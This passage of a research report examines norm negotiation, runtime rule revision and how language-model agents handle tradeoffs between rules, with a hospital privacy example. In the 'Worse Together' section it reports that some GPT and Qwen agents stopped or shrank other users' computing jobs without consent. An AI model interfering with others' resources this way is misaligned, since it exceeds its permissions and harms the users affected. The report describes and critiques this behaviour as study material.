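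The hospital's score favours Nova because it comes from the software agent's own norm-value graph. Nova uses that graph to choose the highest-scoring offers at each depth, whereas the baseline picks at random. The graph also starts from the student's opening offer, so the same final norm can get different scores in different negotiations. No one judged from the hospital's side whether the result protected privacy.

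### What the ratings and transcripts show

Students clearly preferred their agreements with Nova in the concession setting. But they judged from the agency's side, and an agent that gave them whatever they wanted would probably have received high ratings too.

The individual negotiation records fit this explanation. Negotiations with the baseline often lasted 10 to 15 rounds, with the two sides alternating between authorizations and prohibitions. They tended to end in a prohibition or no agreement. Most negotiations with Nova ended in an authorization, the outcome the students had been told to aim for. That could mean Nova was better at finding compromises, or that it conceded more of the patients' privacy.

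A few cases do suggest real bargaining. One student failed to reach an agreement with the baseline in 10 rounds but agreed on an authorization with Nova in 12. Most students accepted Nova's first offer of an authorization, but another student negotiated for five more rounds to revise it. Aydoğan and colleagues report that such negotiations produced more precise norms, which authorized only the role that needed access or added further conditions. Negotiation is supposed to produce outcomes like these, but the paper doesn't count how often they occurred.

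With so few students, one person's ratings can noticeably change the averages. In the challenging setting, one student gave Nova a 1 and the baseline a 10, although the two agreements were similar. Without that student, the average ratings would be 7.3 for Nova and 2.7 for the baseline, instead of 6.4 and 3.7. The student may have confused the two agents or had a good reason to dislike Nova. Either way, dropping the ratings after seeing the results would be hard to justify.

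### Nova always went first

The tool labelled the agents "Opponent-1" and "Opponent-2", so students didn't know which strategy they were facing. But the printed instructions were for everyone to negotiate with Nova (Opponent-2) before the baseline (Opponent-1), so any effect of the order can't be separated from the difference between the agents.

Practice would have helped students in their second negotiation, which would make the baseline look better. Fatigue would have had the opposite effect. Students who had just got an authorization from Nova may also have refused to accept less from the baseline, causing some of the failed negotiations. We can't tell from the results which effect was strongest. Having half the students start with the baseline would have largely solved the problem.

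The task was also much simpler than the hospital's original dispute. Students negotiated only one norm, so they couldn't concede on one norm to gain on another. They also had no stake in the outcome beyond the role they were playing.

### Later tests

No one appears to have replicated the Nova study or run a later experiment in which people negotiate norms of this kind. More recent work consists of simulations and related tasks.

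In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), simulated agents explain their decisions by citing their values instead of exchanging offers. Agents that chose what to reveal kept more of their information private than agents that shared everything or shared their decision rules (p < 0.001, with a large effect). In another test, the agents gave some weight to both freedom and health, for example 0.3 and 0.7, instead of caring almost entirely about one. They became more willing to change their minds, but their social experience got worse because a single action could serve one value and harm the other. Repeating a simulation can make chance an implausible explanation for its results, but it doesn't show that people would behave like the agents.

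Other researchers have studied how software agents settle on rules, but not whether people would prefer the results. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses a single case study to show that agents can start revisions of explicit norms while a system is running. Language models bargain over computing time in *SCARCE* (2026), vote on a fishing policy in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), and repeat a human experiment on fairness in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026).

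The closest later test of negotiation over a system's design also uses language models. In *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five agents each wrote software requirements focused on one quality, such as safety or efficiency, then negotiated over conflicts for up to three rounds. In one case, the safety agent allowed a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor data, while the efficiency agent allowed only 30. They agreed on a fast process that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, with a slower check in the background when something looks wrong. This serves both safety and efficiency better than a limit halfway between 30 and 500 milliseconds would.

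Negotiation resolved 25% of the conflicts that QUARE detected, compared with 66.7% for a rival system called MARE. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many conflicts, so it resolved more in total. For every 100 conflicts that MARE detected and 67 that it resolved, QUARE would have detected 320 and resolved 80. QUARE then used priority weights to deal with the rest. The weights are equal unless the user changes them, and *ArgRE* (2026) criticises this step for offering no formal guarantee that the result is acceptable.

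Cheng and colleagues compared the systems in 180 runs across five projects but did no significance tests. QUARE's requirements covered 98.2% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, against about 48% for its two rivals. That advantage came from a later stage that checks the requirements against the standards, so it isn't evidence that negotiation helped.

### An experiment that could settle it

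Aydoğan and colleagues propose a larger study that could include negotiations between people and tests against other types of agent. To find out whether negotiation produces better norms, the study would also need to compare it with other methods. It could work like this:

1. **Form groups of three.** The members play the hospital administration, the legal department and the government agency. Before they start, each one privately scores a range of possible specifications, as well as the outcome if they fail to agree.
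2. **Assign each group to one method at random.** The members negotiate in person, let Nova agents negotiate for them, vote, or accept the specification with the highest weighted total. Each group uses only one method, so the order can't affect the results.
3. **Include several norms.** Some changes should benefit more than one party, such as a rule against interrupting treatment to get a file. There should also be a conflict that arises only among three norms.
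4. **Have outsiders judge the results.** Patients and hospital staff who don't know which method produced each specification apply it to test cases, such as an unconscious patient or a suspect who refuses consent.

The study should mainly measure how much the parties gain over having no agreement, as a share of the most they could have gained. *PieArena* (2026) uses a similar measure for a business negotiation, in which 23 pairs of MBA students scored an average of 0.874 out of a maximum of 1. If people did equally well when negotiating norms, software would have little room to improve on them, though it might save time. The study should also report the gain of the party that did worst, because a high total can hide a bad deal for one side.

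The sample would have to be much larger than 16 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two methods, the researchers would need about 26 groups per method, or 312 people across all four methods. For a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 64 groups per method, or 768 people.

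## Can norms be rebalanced while the system runs?

Whoever chooses a system's norms has to predict how they will work, and some predictions will be wrong. The agents' preferences may be unknown. Physicians may break a rule more often than expected, or follow it so strictly that treatment slows down. Circumstances and values also change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that major life experiences can shape what a person values.

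A system can respond by revising its norms while it runs. Yan (2025), in *A Regulation Adaptation Model for MAS*, calls the literature on this sparse, but that literature includes one method with a detailed test.

### Monitoring norms and objectives

*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) revises the sanctions for breaking norms without changing the norms' wording. In its example, cars circle a two-lane ring road, and the city council wants short trips and few halted cars. There are two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars, each with a fine for breaking it. The best fines may depend on the *context*, meaning whether traffic is heavy and whether there is an obstacle.

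Their program works in a loop:

1. **Monitor.** It records the context, whether cars obey each norm, and whether the system achieves each objective.
2. **Learn.** It uses these records to train a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probability of some events depends on others. The network estimates how likely the system is to achieve both objectives in each context, depending on which norms the cars obey.
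3. **Check.** If the probability of success is below a threshold that the designer has set, the program picks the context where failure is most likely.
4. **Revise.** It works out whether violations of each norm should rise or fall in that context, then looks for fines that would have this effect.
5. **Repeat.** It imposes the new fines and continues until the system reaches the threshold or there are no new fines to try.

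The program sometimes aims for *more* violations, because perfect compliance doesn't guarantee success. For example, a speed limit that everyone obeys may make trips too long. Setting the fine to 0 in effect switches the norm off.

### What drivers will pay to break a norm

The program needs an estimate of the drivers' preferences to predict the effect of a fine. The simulation has fines from 0 to 3 and four types of driver. "Brave rich" drivers like to go fast and stay close to the car ahead, and will pay up to 2 for each violation. "Brave middle-class" drivers will pay up to 1. "Brave poor" and "cautious" drivers won't pay anything.

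If the four types are equally common, up to 100% of drivers may break a norm when the fine is 0, 50% when it is 1, 25% when it is 2, and none when it is 3. The actual shares can be lower because cautious drivers may drive slowly even without a fine, and heavy traffic can prevent speeding.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the system succeeds 90% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40% when they break it. If drivers break it half the time, the overall success rate is 65%. To reach 80%, the violation rate has to fall to 20%, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A fine of 2 could still leave 25% of drivers speeding, so the program would set the fine at 3.

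### Six ways to choose a revision

Dell'Anna and colleagues compare six strategies for the fourth step:

| Strategy | How it determines what should change |
|---|---|
| Naive synergy | For each norm separately, compares the chance of success when drivers obey it and when they break it |
| Combined synergy | Finds the combination of obeyed and broken norms with the highest chance of success |
| Synergy+MLE | Also considers which norms drivers were most likely breaking when the system failed |
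| State-based | Also considers the overall levels of obedience and success, and revises only some norms at a time |
| Naive sensitivity analysis | Calculates how much violations of each norm must change if violations of the others stay the same |
| n-CPT sensitivity analysis | Calculates how much violations of all the norms must change together |

The first four give only the direction of a change, while the two kinds of sensitivity analysis also give its size, as in the speeding example. In each case, the program looks for untried fines that should have the desired effect and picks those closest to the current fines. If it finds none, it picks untried fines at random.

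### Which strategies worked best

Twelve experiments in a traffic simulator combined three populations of drivers (an equal mix, one that was 75% cautious and one that was 75% brave rich) with four versions of the norms, in which the speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second and the minimum distance was 1 or 2 metres. Each experiment used two contexts, light traffic with an obstacle and heavy traffic without one. Each context had 16 pairs of fines, which gave 16² = 256 configurations, and each strategy was run from every one of them.

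A configuration counts as "optimal" if it reaches the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.99, so in one experiment an "optimal" system could fail half the time. Between 3 and 96 of the 256 configurations were optimal, depending on the experiment.

This table gives the average number of revisions each strategy needed. The first column averages the paper's results for the ten easier experiments. The last row gives the calculated figure for a program that tries configurations at random.

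| Strategy | Ten easier experiments | 4 optimal configurations | 3 optimal configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | **3.6** | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Combined synergy | 4.5 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Synergy+MLE | 4.2 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| State-based | 3.9 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
| Naive sensitivity analysis | 4.8 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| n-CPT sensitivity analysis | 5.4 | **8.0** | **12.2** |
| Random search | 11.2 | 50.4 | 63.3 |

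n-CPT sensitivity analysis had the best average over all 12 experiments, about six revisions, but only because it did so well in the two hardest. In the other ten it was the slowest of the six on average. It also takes more computation, so it is worth using mainly when few configurations work. Naive sensitivity analysis did badly in the hardest cases because it calculates each change as if the other norms would stay the same, and then the program changes them all at once.

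Dell'Anna and colleagues overstate their strategies' advantage over random search. They write that random search would try, on average, 98.8% of the configurations in the hardest experiment and 62.5% in the easiest. Those figures are the shares of configurations that aren't optimal, so they describe the worst case. On average, random search would try about a quarter of the configurations in the hardest experiment and 1% in the easiest. The best strategy was therefore about five times as fast as random search in the hardest experiment, not 20 times.

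### A consent rule that changes twice

A hospital could revise its norms in a similar way. Suppose it wants to treat at least 95% of emergency patients on time and to have no more than two improper disclosures a month. It starts with a ban on disclosing information without consent and revises the ban twice. The figures are made up:

| Version | When physicians may disclose without consent | Treated on time | Improper disclosures per month |
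|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 85% | 1 |
| 2 | in emergencies | 97% | 6 |
| 3 | in emergencies, if the patient is unconscious | 96% | 2 |

Under the first version, the hospital notices that unconscious patients get treatment on time in 60% of cases when physicians obey the ban and in 90% when they break it. It therefore adds an exception for emergencies. Delays fall, but physicians start sharing the files of patients who are awake and could have been asked. The hospital then limits the exception to unconscious patients:

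- p(physician, hospital administration, ¬consent ∧ ¬(emergency ∧ unconscious), disclose information)

The ring-road program could have produced the second version by setting the sanction to 0 in emergencies, but the third only if the hospital was already recording whether patients were conscious.

The comparison between 60% and 90% could also be misleading. Perhaps physicians mostly broke the ban when a specialist was free to help, and those patients would have got faster treatment anyway. A Bayesian network can account for this only if it includes the specialist's availability.

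Violations can also reveal mistakes in translating a norm into a formal policy. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues point out in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, their report on a 2025 seminar, that a deviation may be justified if the formal policy left out something that the informal one allowed. If physicians kept breaking the original ban, n2, with their patients' consent, the hospital should add the missing consent condition instead of punishing them.

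### Learning norms and values from behaviour

Some methods revise the norms themselves. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, use *traces*, records of what agents did over time. They look for a norm that forbids the behaviour that led to failure and allows the behaviour that led to success. According to the survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), finding a single conditional norm that classifies every trace correctly and finding the smallest revision are both *NP-complete*, which means that no known algorithm for either is fast on all large cases. The survey also describes a method by Riad and Golpayegani that creates norms at run time, using a utility function that combines the system's objectives with the agents'.

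Agents may also have to learn which norms are in force. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents assume that a shared set of norms exists and infer its content from what others do. Suppose a new physician thinks there is a 50% chance that colleagues follow a norm against sharing files. If the norm exists, 10% of colleagues would share a file when it was convenient, and if it doesn't, 60% would. After the physician sees three colleagues decline to share, the odds that the norm exists are (0.9/0.4)³, or about 11 to 1. Learning this way helps a newcomer fit in, but it can slow down a revision of the norms because past behaviour remains evidence for the old rule.

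*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns several sets of value weights at once. The program asks agents which of two courses of action they prefer overall and which serves each value better. It then groups agents with similar weights and learns a policy for each group. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what, using five different sets of weights. The program found four groups in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two. The groups' weights matched about 97% of the agents' preferences, compared with 92% for an existing method.

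The program assumes that agents broadly agree on what each value means, an assumption Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think is realistic in medicine. A separate policy for each group works only if the groups can act separately, and the hospital's stakeholders can't because they share a file.

### Aligning norms with values

In the traffic simulation, a fine of 3 makes every driver comply, but it doesn't make anyone care about the council's objectives. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, want to measure this difference. They define a system as being in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can follow both. They describe two ways to approach this state:

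- **Norm revision:** the organisation changes its norms. For example, the hospital might relax its consent rule if physicians keep breaking it to save lives.
- **Value reflection:** members reconsider how they rank their values, or discover a preference they weren't aware of. A physician who shares files casually might give privacy more weight after seeing a patient harmed.

The organisation would look for signs of misalignment, such as repeated violations, challenges to a norm or falling trust. It would identify the norms responsible, generate possible changes, let members deliberate on them, and adopt one. Ajmeri and colleagues also want to predict two *tipping points*, one where a shift in values is large enough to trigger a change in the norms, and another where a norm is so successful that it permanently changes people's values.

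This is still a research agenda. The paper appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas and contains no algorithm or experiment. Researchers have studied norm revision and value learning separately, but they still need a common way to represent norms and values, measures of misalignment, and a theory of how fast each should change.

Equilibrium isn't always desirable either, since a hospital could reach it by persuading patients to care less about privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues partly address this by asking for transparent value reflection that involves people and respects their autonomy. They also accept that being close to equilibrium can be enough, and that some disobedience may be useful. But if a patient refuses consent, no norm about the file can align with the values of both the legal department and the agency. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest choosing revisions through argumentation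 and *computational social choice*, the study of methods such as voting. This brings back the problem of circular majorities.

### What it costs to keep changing the rules

Ajmeri and colleagues warn that agents may fail to coordinate if norms change too quickly. Some norms will also be changed in response to chance variation. A hospital that averages two improper disclosures a month will have four or more in about 14% of months, assuming they occur independently. If it tightened its rule after every such month, it would do so about once every seven months even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

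The hospital could wait for a persistent pattern, but then a bad rule would stay in force longer. It could also make changes gradually. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), agents adjust their beliefs about norms based on how well the norms work. Each update carries over part of the previous ones (called *momentum*), so a single observation has less influence.

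Revision at run time can also do harm, because the program can test a sanction only by imposing it. From one starting point in the hardest traffic experiment, even n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed 162 revisions, which would take a hospital 13.5 years at one a month. Unlike halting a car, disclosing information in a hospital can't be reversed. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that where revisions are burdensome, the program could change only the norms that most affect the objectives. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) proposes negotiating tradeoffs within fixed limits, such as safety and legal requirements. For the hospital, these limits would rule out some experiments on patients.

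The ring-road method also assumes that agents' preferences are fixed and accurately estimated. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences when they join, or the program could learn them from behaviour and update them. They also assume that the norms don't conflict, because they think institutions shouldn't enforce conflicting ones. If an institution does, the program can still work as long as the estimates show which norm each agent would rather break.

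Monitoring can show stakeholders which rules meet a target, but they still have to agree on the target. On the ring road, trips have to take less than 2.5 times the theoretical average, and fewer than 5% of cars can be halted in light traffic, or 25% in heavy traffic. The researchers made the tradeoff between trip time and halted cars when they set these targets, and the program checks only whether the system meets both. The hospital would have stopped at the second version of its consent rule if it had accepted six improper disclosures a month, and it would have rejected the third if it had accepted only one.

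## How do language-model agents handle conflicts and tradeoffs between rules?

Most of the methods described so far need norms in a formal notation. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can follow norms written in ordinary prose, which avoids errors in translating them. For example, a hospital could give the model R2 as written, so the condition "without their consent" would not be lost in translating the rule into n2.

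A solver can't formally check prose rules for conflicts, because the rules often don't state explicitly when they apply and their key words can be vague. Many conflicts therefore appear only when the model is already responding to a request, and it has to resolve them then.

### An order of authority

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for the company's models, every instruction has a level of authority:

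| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Spec | nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | companies that build products on the model, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, or the developer for a default |
| User | people who use the product, plus defaults in the Spec | OpenAI or the developer, or the user for a default |
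| Guideline | defaults in the Spec | any of them, even implicitly |

For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that look like mistakes. The first test is *lex superior* and the second is *lex posterior*, so the order of authority is a priority rule. Unlike a program such as Coco, the model also has to judge what each instruction means and whether two of them conflict.

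Suppose the hospital builds an assistant on such a model and instructs it not to reveal patients' information without their consent. If a physician asks for a file without that consent, the conflict is clear-cut, and the hospital's instruction prevails because the hospital is the developer and the physician is a user. But the hospital might also have told the assistant, in the same message, to help physicians treat emergency patients quickly. When a patient is unconscious and cannot consent, the two instructions can conflict, and neither authority nor timing determines which one prevails.

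In the 2025 edition, OpenAI instructed the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Most root-level rules are prohibitions, and an agent can comply with any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. This fallback would suit the hospital less well, because it would always favour privacy over treatment. Doing nothing keeps a patient's information confidential but leaves the patient untreated.

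### When the instructions run out

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI argues in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance. Under the new edition's five values, the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes considering the circumstances of those affected.

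OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but it doesn't always take priority, because firm safety boundaries still limit what users can ask for. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He also notes that the five values often conflict.

Mowshowitz quotes an example from the Spec in which a user wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can mention consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. This is sensible for a tradeoff among one person's own values, since that person has the authority to settle it. It helps less in the hospital, where a physician using the assistant has no authority to trade a patient's privacy against national security.

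Some parts of the Spec also list considerations for the model to balance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a list for side effects. The model should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, while still finishing the task quickly and effectively. The list resembles a weighted sum without the weights. Nobody has to put the considerations on a common scale, but two models can balance them differently without either clearly violating the list.

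More capable models won't necessarily remove this problem. As OpenAI puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In this report's terms, they illustrate clear-cut conflicts, but the model needs help with tradeoffs. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

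### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how language models respond when they have to choose between values (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write a request for each pair that would force a tradeoff. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

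Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale for each request from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated process used it to score every response on both values. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taken for whichever value the models differ on more. Zhang and colleagues count 1.5 or more as high. The standard deviation is exactly 1.5 when half the models score 1 and half score 4.

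Among 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Some differences were between companies' models. Claude models, for example, tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. When the rules leave a tradeoff open, the outcome therefore depends partly on which company's model the user has.

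To find out how disagreement relates to breaches of the rules, Zhang and colleagues checked responses from five OpenAI models against an earlier edition of OpenAI's Spec. Three language models acted as judges. The table counts a response as flagged if most of the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous:

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
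|---|---|---|---|
| all scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The third column is bound to rise somewhat, because more varied responses are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules themselves may be the problem. In a finer breakdown, the share with all five flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

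Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions among these cases. In one, answering a risky request would breach the safety rules, while refusing would breach the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. But even in the scenarios where the models disagreed most, the judges passed at least one response about 90% of the time. So the judges usually found an acceptable option, and the models' disagreement is better evidence of an open tradeoff than of a contradiction.

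The judges' opinions are uncertain, since each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. One judge rejected an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while another accepted it as educational. A formal checker would give the same verdict every time, but it could only check the rules as someone had formalised them.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models comply better with the Spec, which it attributes mainly to real improvement and partly to judging old models by new rules. Better compliance wouldn't necessarily mean less disagreement, because in some of the study's scenarios the models gave very different responses that all complied.

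### Two goals that a team can't both meet

A team of agents can handle a tradeoff differently from a single agent that uses the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500.

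The goals are incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27 to catch 95% of cases. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half of the cases. The instructions don't rank the goals, so the agents have to decide how far to miss each one.

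In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will balance two goals.

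Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. This table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement (percentage points) | Improvement not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
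|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Only the combination of safety lead and safety document worked reliably across models, and it still left one model with a gap of 8 points in the news task.

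Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Programmers kept to their own parts of the program, as they normally should, so nobody took charge of patients' safety. Singh's directed norms address the same problem by naming the party accountable for each norm. Telling all the programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did safety reviews.

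One weakness in the evidence for this explanation is that the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour was first given the outcome of each run. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced which passages it picked out.

Appointing a safety lead also doesn't show that a team can weigh two goals well. The lead must ensure the system meets the safety goal, but nobody has the same duty for cost, so the arrangement works much like a priority rule in favour of safety. Srinivasan and colleagues measure success by how closely a team matches a single agent, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree with the single agent's choice. Comparing this team with one that has a cost lead would show whether a lead helps whichever goal it is responsible for.

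### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and compete for a shared resource. It compared teams of these agents with a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models.

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients need appointments, but the calendar is full. An agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and finds another appointment for the routine patient who has to move. The other scenarios involve a computing budget, a queue of software changes waiting to go into a release, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

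| Shared resource | Coordinator: Opus / Sonnet | Separate agents that can communicate: Opus / Sonnet | Separate agents with extra guidance: Opus / Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | better than the coordinator with four or eight users |
| Release queue | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 | 95 / 92 |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

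Much of the extra guidance told agents what to prioritize. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The new instructions required same-day visits for urgent patients, and told agents to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. In the release queue, the instructions gave agents the release manager's order of priority and told them which change to leave out. The coordinators didn't have this guidance, so the results don't show that separate agents would do better than coordinators if both had it.

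Some failures came from unread messages and had little to do with priorities. In the group orders and bookings, agents usually sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change, and 73.1% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Negotiating agents would need a similar safeguard to make sure they read each offer before acting.

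The scores also leave out some tradeoffs. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because the score counts the value of completed work. It ignores whether users agreed to the interference, so a stakeholder who cared about consent would rank the agents differently.

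None of these three studies directly compares clear-cut conflicts with tradeoffs. Zhang and colleagues used only tradeoffs, and Srinivasan and colleagues never ranked the two goals. The release queue comes closest, because agents faced the same scenarios with and without an agreed order. But it had only three scenarios, and the researchers had assigned a value to every change in advance. A direct test could give agents R2 and R3 twice, once with a rule about which prevails that all stakeholders accept, and once without it. If the rule makes the conflict clear-cut, different models should reach the same result with the rule and diverge without it.
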